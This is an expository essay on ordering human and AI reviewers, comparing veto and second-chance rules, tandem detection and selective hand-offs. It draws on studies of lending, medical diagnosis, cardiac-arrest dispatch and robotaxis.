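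The veto works if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request is then a signal to stop the robot. The robot is only 50% sure that this operator is the kind who would want to stop a hazardous grab, but Tong calculates that the arrangement still gains an average of 96 per proposal over never asking. The value of inaction matters here too. If stopping the robot were worth 60 instead of 0, perhaps because a worker could fetch the item by hand, that would exceed the +49. The operator would then stop the robot whenever it asked, even without treating the request as a warning.

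### Vetoes and second chances

A veto can only turn action into inaction, but a layer can also have the opposite power, to act on a case the other layer has turned down. Under the *veto rule* the bank lends only if both the AI and the officer favour the loan, and under the *second-chance rule* it lends if either does. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations of these two kinds, calling them *hierarchies* and *polyarchies*. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of every level. In a polyarchy, each person can accept a project alone, and a project that one person rejects goes to another.

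A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and a polyarchy rejects fewer good ones, so the better choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose an AI and a human judge cases independently, with the same acceptance rates as in the first loan example, but only half the cases are good. Acting on a good case gains 1, acting on a bad case loses L, and doing nothing gives 0. The last three columns show the average payoff per case.

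| Design | Good cases acted on | Bad cases acted on | L = 0.2 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Human alone | 80% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Veto rule | 72% | 2% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Second-chance rule | 98% | 28% | 0.46 | 0.35 | −0.21 |

The veto rule does best when mistaken action costs the bank a lot, and the second-chance rule does best when it costs little. At L = 1, all four designs tie, even though they act on very different numbers of cases. Sah and Stiglitz's analysis explains the tie. All four designs act when both layers accept a case and hold back when both refuse it, so they differ only in how they treat split decisions. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI accepts and the human refuses 90 good cases and 90 bad ones, while the human accepts and the AI refuses 40 good cases and 40 bad ones. When a good case gains exactly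 what a bad one loses, the gains and losses in each group cancel, so it makes no difference whether the bank acts on either group.

The general test is whether a case is worth accepting when one layer accepts it and the other rejects it. If it is, one layer's acceptance is enough. If it isn't, every acceptance needs a second review. Sah and Stiglitz derived this for two equally good reviewers. With unequal reviewers, cases that only the human accepts and cases that only the AI accepts need separate tests, and sometimes it is best to follow the better reviewer on both. For instance, if the human in the example accepted 90% of good cases instead of 80%, then at L = 1 the human alone would earn 0.40, compared with 0.395 for the veto rule and about 0.35 for both the AI alone and the second-chance rule.

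The results in the table match the lesson of the off-switch game. At L = 4.5, the acts that the AI favours are on average exactly as good as inaction. Adding the human veto to the AI helps most at this point, raising the payoff from zero to 0.315. The gain shrinks as L moves away from 4.5 in either direction, and at L = 0.2 the veto lowers the payoff by 0.07.

Changing the inaction payoff has much the same effect as changing L. Measured against inaction, a right act gains 1 − s and a wrong one loses L + s, so the ratio (L + s)/(1 − s) replaces L. The two rules tie when L = 1 and s = 0. If s falls to −0.5, the ratio becomes 1/3 and the second-chance rule does better. If s rises to 0.5, the ratio becomes 3 and the veto rule does better. Above a ratio of 36, the bank should refuse even cases that both layers accept, and below 1/36 it should act even on cases that both refuse, so at these extremes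 both reviewers are redundant.

The results also depend on the mix of cases. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) study the same two rules in medicine, where they call the veto rule "diagnostic skepticism" and the second-chance rule "diagnostic alertness". They note that skepticism can beat the doctor alone when a disease is rare, and alertness can beat the AI alone when it is common. If 10% of the cases in the example are good and all mistakes count equally, the veto rule gets 95.4% of cases right, compared with 89% for the human alone. If 90% are good, the second-chance rule gets 95.4% right, compared with 89% for the AI alone.

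### Settling disagreements case by case

Neither rule lets anyone judge who is right in a particular disagreement. A doctor with final authority can do that, though not always well. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, the combination beats both of them only if it handles both kinds of disagreement well. Decisions that side with the human must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that side with the AI.

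They checked this in seven sets of clinical data in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. In three of them, the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' initial diagnoses and the AI's. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own reading over the AI's 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. In a study of bowel endoscopy, doctors overruled the AI 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the AI. A fixed rule of always following the AI would have been more accurate than the radiologists' final decisions in the knee study, while the doctors' discretion improved accuracy in the endoscopy study.

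A team can also choose a point between the two fixed rules. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which one human and an AI decide independently, and a second human settles any disagreement. The AI's output is a probability, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as a yes. If the cutoff is so low that the AI's answer is always yes, a yes from either human is enough, as under the second-chance rule. If it is so high that the AI's answer is always no, both humans must say yes, as under the veto rule. Intermediate cutoffs give intermediate trade-offs, and the team can change the cutoff without retraining anyone.

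With more reviewers, combining the rules can reduce both kinds of mistake. If two officers who each accept 80% of good cases and 10% of bad ones must agree, they accept 64% and 1%. If the bank uses two such pairs and lends when either pair approves, it accepts 87% of the good cases and 2% of the bad, which improves on a single officer in both respects. Sah and Stiglitz show that repeating this construction can make screening as close to perfect as one likes, provided that each reviewer does better than chance. The only limit is then the cost of the reviews. The result assumes that reviewers make independent errors, so four officers with the same training and the same credit files would perform much worse than these figures suggest.

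### When doing nothing is dangerous

In an emergency, inaction can be far worse than a mistaken act, so the theory favours the second-chance rule over the veto. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial test, reporting a Copenhagen trial of an AI that listened to emergency calls and raised an alert when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Across 1,110 confirmed arrests, the AI recognised 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%. The AI also raised many more false alarms, as only 17.8% of its alerts were real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

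The trial showed dispatchers the alert in a random half of the calls that triggered one and suppressed it in the rest. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, so they effectively had a veto over the AI. Among the confirmed arrests the AI had flagged, they recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. (Both figures exceed 77.5% because they leave out the arrests that the AI missed.) Dispatchers also weren't significantly faster with the alert.

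Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had heeded every alert, which amounts to the second-chance rule, they would have recognised another 54 arrests and sent another 1,519 ambulances, a 2.7% increase in ambulance dispatches. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A city should therefore prefer the second-chance rule if it considers a missed arrest more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance. Almost any city probably would, at least while it has ambulances to spare.

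The calculation may favour the AI more than a real trial of the rule would. Recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm may be unavailable when another patient needs it. The evidence has grown slowly since. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, included only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

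Defibrillators offer the same choice in hardware. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes the fully automatic device, which delivers a shock by itself, from the "automated" one, which only advises a shock and leaves an operator to deliver it. The time until the shock is the most important determinant of survival, so a bystander who hesitates over the button is exercising a veto, perhaps without meaning to. The button does give that bystander a chance to check that nobody is touching the patient. In a comparison of fully automatic and semiautomatic devices, *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, 226 of 236 untrained people managed to deliver a shock. That is an impressive result for the designers, but a failure rate of 4% would be far too high in the loan example with s = −3. (The ten failures needn't have been due to the button, since some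 of the devices didn't require one.)

Waiting for a human can cause harm. The off-switch game leaves this out because its robot loses nothing by waiting. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a human to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

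A confirmation rule that had worked in smaller power cuts failed in this one because the requests weren't independent. The same power cut made the cars unsure, slowed the humans' answers, and made a stationary car more disruptive than usual. Some robotaxis were blocking others, as a commentary from Stanford CIS pointed out, so the disruption one stationary car caused depended on how many others were also doing nothing. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

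An AI may need approval before it acts, or it may act unless someone objects. The two arrangements differ only when the human doesn't respond. In the loan example, suppose the officer judges perfectly but fails to respond 10% of the time. With s = −3, requiring approval leaves the bank 0.38 worse off per loan than letting the AI lend unchecked, while lending unless the officer objects leaves it very slightly better off. With s = 0, requiring approval adds 0.26 and lending unless the officer objects adds 0.36. The two are equally good at s = 1, and requiring approval is better above that. The default when the human doesn't respond should therefore be whichever is better on average, acting or not acting.

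Designers can also make inaction less harmful. As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over and park. A parked car does as little as one stalled at a junction, but it doesn't block traffic. In the loan example, raising s from −3 to 0 this way would increase the rate of random errors that a human veto can tolerate from 0.4% to 22%.

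## What the second decider knows about the first

A loan officer who sees the AI's verdict before deciding can overturn a refusal when the file looks excellent and let it stand when the file looks merely good. A fixed veto or second-chance rule doesn't allow this flexibility. Engineers who design sensor networks call this arrangement *tandem detection*. The first detector compresses its evidence into a short message, often just a yes or no, and the second combines that message with its own full evidence to decide.

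Papastavrou and Athans prove in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment* that two detectors in tandem can always do at least as well as two detectors that send their verdicts to a fixed rule. The second detector in the tandem could form its own verdict and then apply the rule to both verdicts itself, so the extra freedom can't hurt if used well.

Using it well means changing the standard of proof. Suppose the officer measures a file by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely such a file is to come from an applicant who would repay than from one who would default. Without the AI, the officer approves when the ratio exceeds some cutoff. The AI's verdict multiplies that cutoff by

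- (share of bad applicants the AI approves) / (share of good applicants it approves), if the AI approved;
- (share of bad applicants the AI refuses) / (share of good applicants it refuses), if the AI refused.

The AI in the first loan example approves 90% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. If the officer's cutoff is 1 without the AI, it becomes 0.8/0.1 = 8 after a refusal and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 after an approval. The officer should overturn a refusal only if the file is at least 8 times as likely to come from a good applicant as from a bad one, and overturn an approval only if it is at least 4.5 times as likely to come from a bad one.

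For this calculation, the officer must know how often the AI errs in each direction. The AI's mistakes must also be unrelated to what the officer sees in the file, both among good applicants and among bad ones.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Giving the last word to the more accurate layer can be a mistake, even when both layers are honest and competent. Suppose X and Y answer the same yes-or-no question, where yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the two layers' errors are independent. X is right 80% of the time and is always equally sure. Y is sure in half the cases and is right in 95% of those. In the other half it is right only 55% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

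If X goes first, Y can keep its own answer when it is sure and adopt X's answer when it isn't. The pair is then right in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5% of cases.

If Y goes first and passes on only its verdict, X receives an answer that is right 75% of the time. X alone is right 80% of the time, so X should keep its own answer whenever they disagree. The pair is then right 80% of the time, the same as X alone.

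| Order and message | Cases right |
|---|---|
| X, then Y | 87.5% |
| Y, then X, with Y's verdict only | 80% |
| Y, then X, with an alarm only when Y is sure of "yes" | 83.75% |
| Y, then X, with Y's verdict and its confidence | 87.5% |

If Y also passes on its confidence, X can follow Y's sure answers and ignore the others, so the order no longer matters. Without the confidence, Y's verdict leaves out Y's most useful information, which is whether to trust that verdict. Nothing is lost when X goes first, because X's verdict contains all the information X has. A bank could also use Y's confidence to decide which cases need a second layer at all.

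The third row shows that Y can do better even with a single yes or no, if X understands the code. Y raises an alarm only when it is sure the answer is "yes", which happens in a quarter of cases. When there is an alarm, X follows it and is right 95% of the time. Otherwise, X relies on its own answer, which is right 80% of the time. So the most helpful message from a first layer isn't necessarily its best guess.

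The example also shows how Zhong's rule of putting the layer with the higher c/e last can fail. Working alone, X gets 80% of cases right regardless of the earlier decision, so its c/e is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Y's is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the rule would put X last. But when Y follows X, it corrects 47.5% of X's errors and spoils only 2.5% of X's right answers, which gives it a c/e of 19. When X follows Y, X's c/e is 4 if it sees only Y's verdict and 9.8 if it also sees Y's confidence, even though X's ability is the same.

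### When the better detector should go first

X is arguably not better than Y. If Y says "yes" only when sure, it catches 47.5% of the true cases and raises false alarms on 2.5% of the rest, which X can't match. Papastavrou and Athans therefore call one detector better than another only if it catches at least as many true cases at every false-alarm rate, and more at some. They show that even under this stricter definition, the better detector doesn't always belong last.

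In their example, both answers are again equally likely. The weaker detector sees a sign pointing to the right answer 50% of the time, a sign pointing to the wrong one 10% of the time, and nothing useful the remaining 40%. If it has to guess when it sees nothing useful, it is right 70% of the time overall. The better detector is right 75% of the time.

When the better detector goes first, the weaker one follows its own sign if it has one and otherwise adopts the better detector's verdict. The pair is then right in 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 80% of cases. When the better detector goes last, the pair is right in only 78.75% of cases, because the weaker detector has to answer "yes" or "no" even when it has no sign, and the better detector can't tell those answers from ones based on real evidence.

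The best order depends on the odds. If "yes" is 2.5 times as likely as "no", the pair errs in 18.29% of cases with the better detector first and 17.86% with it last. Counting a blank as a "yes" then loses less, because "yes" is the sensible guess anyway. If the weaker detector can send three different messages instead of two, it can report that it saw nothing, and the better detector should go last even at equal odds.

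These differences are small in absolute terms, but they can be large in relative terms. In another of Papastavrou and Athans's examples, the numbers can be chosen so that the pair errs in 0.1% of cases with the better detector first and 0.5% with it last. The ratio of the error rates can grow without limit, although the difference between them shrinks towards zero as it does. Papastavrou and Athans still recommend putting the better detector last as a simple default.

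That default is safe for some kinds of evidence. When the observations follow exponential distributions, Papastavrou and Athans prove that the better detector should always go last. If it goes first, the pair's best rule is to answer "yes" whenever either detector does. This second-chance rule works equally well in either order, so the pair does at least as well with the better detector last. For bell-curve (Gaussian) noise of equal variance, they found the same result numerically but had no proof.

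Later work mostly agrees. Akofor (2016), in *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection*, found that the better sensor should decide last when signals are weak and the noise is Gaussian. Yagnik (2019), in *Decentralized Detection With Correlated Gaussian Observations*, allowed the two sensors' noise to be correlated. At signal strengths where simple cutoffs work well, putting the better sensor last gave slightly fewer errors. It also made the pair less sensitive to a badly chosen cutoff for the first sensor, which may matter more to a bank that can't calibrate its AI exactly.

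The final decider can also give two answers, one before and one after hearing from the other. Akofor studied a pair of sensors in which the final decider sends a provisional yes or no, receives the other sensor's reply and then decides. This exchange can improve a test on a fixed amount of data, though the advantage disappears in the limit of very large samples. In the bank, the officer would record a first impression, the AI would take it into account, and the officer would then decide the case.

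### A second decider with the wrong beliefs

Engineers can program a sensor with the right cutoff, but a loan officer has to rely on their own sense of the odds. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) adds such personal beliefs to the tandem model. The truth is 0 or 1, and each decider sees every earlier verdict and a signal of the truth with Gaussian noise added. Each starts with a belief about how likely 0 is, which may be wrong, and assumes that everyone before them had the same belief and the same amount of noise. Each decider tries to make their own decision as accurate as possible.

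A pair can make fewer errors when both deciders are wrong about the odds than when both know them. When 0 has a 30% chance and both deciders have equal noise, the final error rate is lowest if the first believes the chance is 38% and the second believes it is 23%. The pair then errs in 21.86% of cases, compared with 22.14% when both believe the true chance. A first decider who more readily reports the less likely answer gives the second more useful information, much like Y's alarm, and the second compensates by being harder to convince.

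People's beliefs about odds are distorted in a particular way, according to prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk. Seo and colleagues represent the distortion with the Prelec function, which turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α is below 1, small probabilities look larger than they are and large ones look smaller. If α is above 1, the distortion is reversed. The paper then examines how closely a person with the best-fitting α and β could imitate the ideal beliefs.

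When the first decider has somewhat less noise than the last, Prelec beliefs closely fit the ideal ones. They raise the error rate by at most about 0.09 percentage points above the ideal, while believing the true odds raises it by up to 0.39 points. When the last decider has much less noise, the Prelec function can't reproduce the shape of the ideal beliefs, and the error rate rises by up to 1.87 points, compared with 0.60 for the true odds. Seo and colleagues conclude that an AI with less noise than the human should advise first and let the human decide, while an AI with more noise should perhaps take the human's verdict and decide last.

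This advice puts the more precise party first, the opposite of the usual result for Gaussian noise. It is based on how well human-shaped beliefs fit each position, but comparing the total error of the two orders can favour putting the less precise party first. In one example, the odds are even, so the fitted Prelec functions cause no distortion, and the AI's noise has half the standard deviation of the officer's. Alone, the AI errs in 15.9% of cases and the officer in 30.9%. The table applies the model to both orders.

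| Order | Errors if the second layer assumes the first is as reliable as itself | Errors if it knows how reliable the first is |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then officer | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| Officer, then AI | 15.7% | 14.0% |

The AI should go last in both columns. At other odds, the officer's distorted beliefs could change the comparison, so Seo and colleagues' advice may hold for some kinds of case. Another difficulty with putting the AI first is that the ideal human to go last underrates unlikely answers, whereas research on prospect theory usually finds that people exaggerate small probabilities.

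Knowing the first layer's reliability matters at least as much here as the order does. If an officer assumes the AI is no better than they are, they overturn it too readily, and the pair does worse than the AI alone. That officer corrects 38% of the AI's errors and overturns 9.6% of its right answers, for a quality of 4. If an officer with the same eyesight and the same files knows how good the AI is, they correct only 12% of its errors but overturn only 1.5% of its right answers, for a quality of 8.

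The AI's rates also change when it learns how often the officer errs. Its correction rate rises from 57% to 72% and its new-error rate from 3.3% to 8.0%. Its quality falls from 17 to 9, but the pair makes fewer mistakes because the officer's verdicts often need correcting. A rule based on fixed correction rates can't describe this, because c and e depend on what the second layer believes about the first.

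### Errors in common

A second opinion is most valuable when it would be wrong for different reasons than the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI just repeats the doctor's conclusion, the chance is still 6.5%.

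Shared errors can also reverse the best order. Suppose all of X's mistakes fall in the half of cases where Y is unsure. X is still right in 80% of cases overall, but it is right in every case where Y is sure and in only 60% of the others. If Y goes last and follows the same policy as before, the pair is right in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% of cases, compared with 80% for X alone. The pair does worse because Y uses its own answer only when it is sure, and X is already right in all of those cases.

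Y could avoid the damage if it knew where X made mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines what a person must know about an AI to be certain of gaining from it. The person makes a numerical forecast and knows how reliable that forecast is. They can also see how their forecasts correlate with the AI's, which is easy to check, but they don't know exactly how well the AI's forecasts track the truth.

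If the person did know that, almost any new information in the AI's forecast would help. Without it, they can still be certain of gaining if the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors are either uncorrelated with the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction. The person then takes the part of the AI's forecast that their own doesn't predict and moves their forecast a cautious distance towards it.

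If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain is possible only when

shared error < (AI's minimum link with the truth) × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

The shared error and the link with the truth are both covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. If half the variation in a person's forecasts is noise, the shared error must be less than half of the AI's minimum link with the truth. For an expert whose forecasts are 10% noise, it must be less than a tenth of that minimum.

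Human and language model errors tend to be correlated. The correlation between human errors and GPT-5-series errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on forecasts of 43 social science experiments. On ForecastBench, the cautious combination did no better than the human forecasts after statistical recalibration, but on the experiments it reduced their average squared error by about 3%.

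Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.498 and −0.338. The second was the only negative correlation among the twelve combinations of prompt and task. The prompt raised the squared error of the model's own forecasts of the experiments from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the gain from combining them with the human forecasts rose from about 3% to 6%. An AI that is worse on its own can therefore be a better second opinion. These models are older, and newer ones may err differently, but greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's errors more independent.

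### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also fail to notice that an AI is repeating what they already know. If the officer and the AI both rely on a missed tax payment, the officer may count it once in their own judgement and again in the AI's. Amin and colleagues call this *correlation neglect* and build their model around it.

In the model, the human and the AI each average some of the available clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each party's precision, τ, is the inverse of the variance of its error, and the background information that everyone shares has a precision τ₀. A human who treats the AI's estimate as independent ends up with an average squared error of

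1/T + 2λτ_AI/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_human + τ_AI

The first term is the error the human would have if the evidence really were independent. The second is the error added by the overlap. Acting alone, the human has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_human), and the AI has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_AI).

The table gives the result when the background information is exactly as precise as the human's own. It expresses the AI's precision as a multiple of the human's.

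| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Below 2.19 | Above 2.19 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With little overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. With 60% overlap, a weak AI does harm, because it adds little new information and the human double-counts the rest. At the same overlap, a stronger AI helps, until it becomes so good that the human's double-counting does more harm than the human's own clues do good. With 80% overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the bank should use only the human or only the AI, whichever is more precise.

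Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best. This conclusion depends entirely on the human misjudging the overlap. A human who allowed for it correctly would always benefit from the AI and always add something to it.

In the model, the human combines the two estimates, but the same formulas suggest what would happen if the AI did it. Suppose the overlap is 60%, the AI is 0.8 times as precise as the human, and both the human's precision and τ₀ equal 1. The human alone has an error of 0.50, and a human who double-counts the AI's estimate has an error of 0.48. An AI that received the human's estimate and knew the overlap could reduce the error to 0.46. So it could be better for the less precise party to decide last, as long as it is the one that knows which evidence is shared.

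Overlap doesn't necessarily fall as AI improves. Amin and colleagues argue that if a new model draws more clues from the same pool, the human will already have about the same share of the model's clues as before. That share would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of data, or if the human stopped looking at what the AI already covers. A bank can try to reduce the overlap by having its officers spend their time on interviews and site visits instead.

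### Do loan officers add anything?

Some of the best evidence on whether a person who decides after an AI has information the AI lacks comes from lending. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI made all its lending decisions. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI refused so many applicants that the company brought back loan officers to make the final decision. An officer now receives the AI's recommended verdict, amount, interest rate and term, then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application.

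Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 loans approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, officers lent more than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000), charged lower interest (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and allowed longer terms. For each loan, the study compared the company's profit with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms.

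The officers' changes raised profit on 52% of loans, and the median change was a gain of 0.02%. But a small number of very large losses made the average change a loss of 0.495% of the amount lent.

The good changes tended to come with information the AI lacked. Chen and colleagues searched the officers' written comments on their decisions for remarks about the borrower's suppliers and customers, support from relatives, explanations of lawsuits and personal referrals. Using more of this information was associated with higher profit, by roughly 0.2 to 0.9% of the amount lent, depending on the measure. Personal connections, pressure to meet targets, complicated applications and tiredness were all associated with lower profit, so an officer can have useful information and still make the decision worse.

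We can't tell from the study whether the officers were right to override the AI's refusals. The comparison assumes that the company would have made those loans on the AI's suggested terms, even though the AI advised against making them. It also leaves out every application that the officers turned down, including any that the AI would have approved. The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical too, since a borrower might have repaid a smaller, more expensive loan differently.

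A field experiment described by Chen and colleagues is more favourable to human judgement. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied companies that use automated recommendations when extending trade credit to their customers, and gave half of the lenders more freedom to depart from the recommendations. Those lenders saw a larger reduction in credit risk, especially for private clients without social media accounts. This fits the idea that people add most where the machine has the least information. However, trade credit is short-term and tied to a sale, so the result may not apply to ordinary loans.

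Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, could isolate the effect of human review more cleanly. LendingClub, an American online lending platform, priced loans by algorithm and then sent a random subset of borrowers for human verification. Using applications from 2007 to 2020, Woo and colleagues compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles who differed only in whether a person had reviewed them.

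Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would later default, even after accounting for the AI's own rates. A higher rate could itself push a borrower into default, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from risk that the reviewers had recognised. They concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected recognised risk.

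Woo and colleagues think the reviewers saw the same information as the algorithm and interpreted it differently. Verification may also have turned up details that the recorded profiles don't contain. Either way, the reviewers added information, but not every increase was necessarily justified. Woo and colleagues attribute some of the increases to caution, because a reviewer may worry more about a default than about overcharging a borrower. A bank could keep the information and remove the caution by treating the reviewer's adjustment as a signal, learning how much it predicts, and letting an algorithm set the final rate.

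The Chinese lender could try something similar, since its officers already write down much of what they learn. If an AI could read those comments and had data on how reliable each officer was, it could decide last without losing the information from the interview. But if the officer passed on only "approve" or "refuse", most of that information would be lost, and it would probably be better for the officer to decide last.

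## Handing over only the hard cases

The Chinese lender's officers spend about half an hour meeting each applicant, whether or not they learn anything. A bank can save much of that time if its second layer reviews only the cases that the first layer leaves undecided. The order of the layers then affects how much time the bank spends as well as what it decides.

### Which layer is cheaper to put first

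Under the veto rule, a case that the first layer refuses goes no further. If layer A costs k_A per case and passes on a share q_A of the cases, putting A ahead of B costs

k_A + q_A·k_B

per case. The opposite order costs k_B + q_B·k_A. Collecting each layer's cost on its own side shows that A should go first when

k_A/(1 − q_A) < k_B/(1 − q_B)

A layer stops a share 1 − q of the cases, so its cost per case stopped is k/(1 − q). The layer with the lower cost per case stopped goes first.

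An AI that costs 0.1 per case and passes on 60% of cases costs 0.25 per case stopped. A human who costs 10 per case and passes on 50% costs 20 per case stopped. Putting the AI first costs 0.1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.1 per case, while putting the human first costs 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 10.05. Even if the AI stopped only one case in a hundred, putting it first would still save 0.05 per case.

Accuracy doesn't appear in this rule because a veto gives the same decisions in either order, as long as neither layer reacts to the other. The second-chance rule works the same way, except that a case stops when a layer approves it. In the first loan example, where the officer cost $50 a file and the AI $1, putting the AI first under the second-chance rule would leave the officer only the 24% of files the AI had refused. The bank would spend $13 per application, compared with $39 under the veto rule.

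In a *selective hand-off*, the first layer settles the cases it is sure of, in either direction, and sends the rest to the second. The formula still gives the cost, with 1 − q as the share settled. But the order now affects the decisions too, because nobody checks the settled cases. If the AI has a chance r of being wrong about a case and the human a chance h, a mistake costs M, and the human's time costs k, then handing the case over pays when

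(r − h) × M > k

If a mistake costs 100 and consulting the human costs 10, handing over a case is worthwhile only if the human is more than 10 percentage points less likely than the AI to get that case wrong. If both would be guessing on a case, it should stay with the AI, however unsure the AI is.

### Letting the less knowledgeable layer try first

Economists model the same arrangement among people. In the *knowledge hierarchies* that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, less knowledgeable workers attempt every problem, and more knowledgeable "solvers" take only those the workers can't solve. Ide and Talamàs added AI to these hierarchies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023).

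In the simplest version, problems run from easy to hard, and anyone who can solve a hard one can also solve every easier one. Suppose an AI can solve the easiest 70% and an expert the easiest 90%, and the expert has time for ten problems a day. Working alone, the expert solves nine. If the AI goes first, it can take on about 33 problems, solve 23, and pass the other ten to the expert, who solves about seven. Together they solve about 30 of the 33, which is the expert's 90% success rate on more than three times as many problems.

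The expert's success rate has dropped from 90% to 67% because the expert no longer gets the easy problems. A manager who tracked only that rate might wrongly conclude that the expert was getting worse. If the expert went first, the AI would be useless, because it can't solve any problem the expert has failed to solve.

Now suppose the AI is the more knowledgeable one, solving 95% of problems to the human's 60%. If people consult it only when they are stuck, they bring it 40% of the problems, it solves seven eighths of those, and the pair solves 95% overall. The AI would also solve 95% if it went first, and nobody would have to spend time on a first attempt. At the costs used above, consulting the AI only when stuck costs 10.04 per problem, while using the AI alone costs 0.1.

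Using the AI as a helper makes sense if it is expensive (here, more than about 16.7 per problem) or if it can't make the first attempt, perhaps because someone has to examine a patient in person. Otherwise the AI goes first, whether it has more or less knowledge than the human. Its knowledge determines whether a human is needed after it.

People and AI systems rarely rank so neatly. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), each problem has two requirements, and an agent must meet both to solve it. For example, an AI might meet the first requirement in 90% of problems and the second in 50%, while a human meets the first in 50% and the second in 90%. If the two requirements vary independently, each solves 45% of problems alone. If whichever goes first passes on the problems it can't solve, together they solve 65%, in either order.

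If the human and the AI could combine the AI's grasp of the first requirement with the human's grasp of the second, they would solve 81% of problems. *The Turing Valley* calls this kind of gain "integration". Handing over whole problems misses this gain, so 16% of problems stay unsolved even though the human and the AI together know enough to solve them.

### When the first layer doesn't know it has failed

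A knowledge hierarchy works only if the first layer detects its own failures. A junior lawyer who can't find the answer usually notices, but a language model in the same position may produce an answer anyway, so the case never reaches the expert.

In the earlier example, the AI can solve 70% of problems and the expert can solve 90%. Each problem that ends without a right answer adds a loss of 100. The AI detects the same share of its failures at every level of difficulty.

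| Arrangement | Problems the expert sees | Problems solved | Total cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 100% | 90% | 20.0 |
| AI first, recognises all its failures | 30% | 90% | 13.1 |
| AI first, recognises half | 15% | 80% | 21.6 |
| AI first, recognises none | 0% | 70% | 30.1 |

The AI has to recognise about 59% of its failures before it is worth placing ahead of the expert. The cost-ordering rule does not account for this. An AI that settles 85% of problems has a lower cost per problem settled than one that settles 70%, whether or not it settles them correctly. The expert's workload can fall because the AI is capable or because it is overconfident. To find out which, somebody has to check a random sample of the cases the AI settled.

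People who go first have a similar difficulty. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who hand some decisions to an AI that then acts without review. A person sees only some features of each case, so they have to treat cases that look the same to them in the same way. For instance, a driver who can't see hidden driveways can't hand over the wheel only on roads that have them. People therefore compare the AI's average performance with their own across each category of cases that look the same, and hand over all of the category or none of it.

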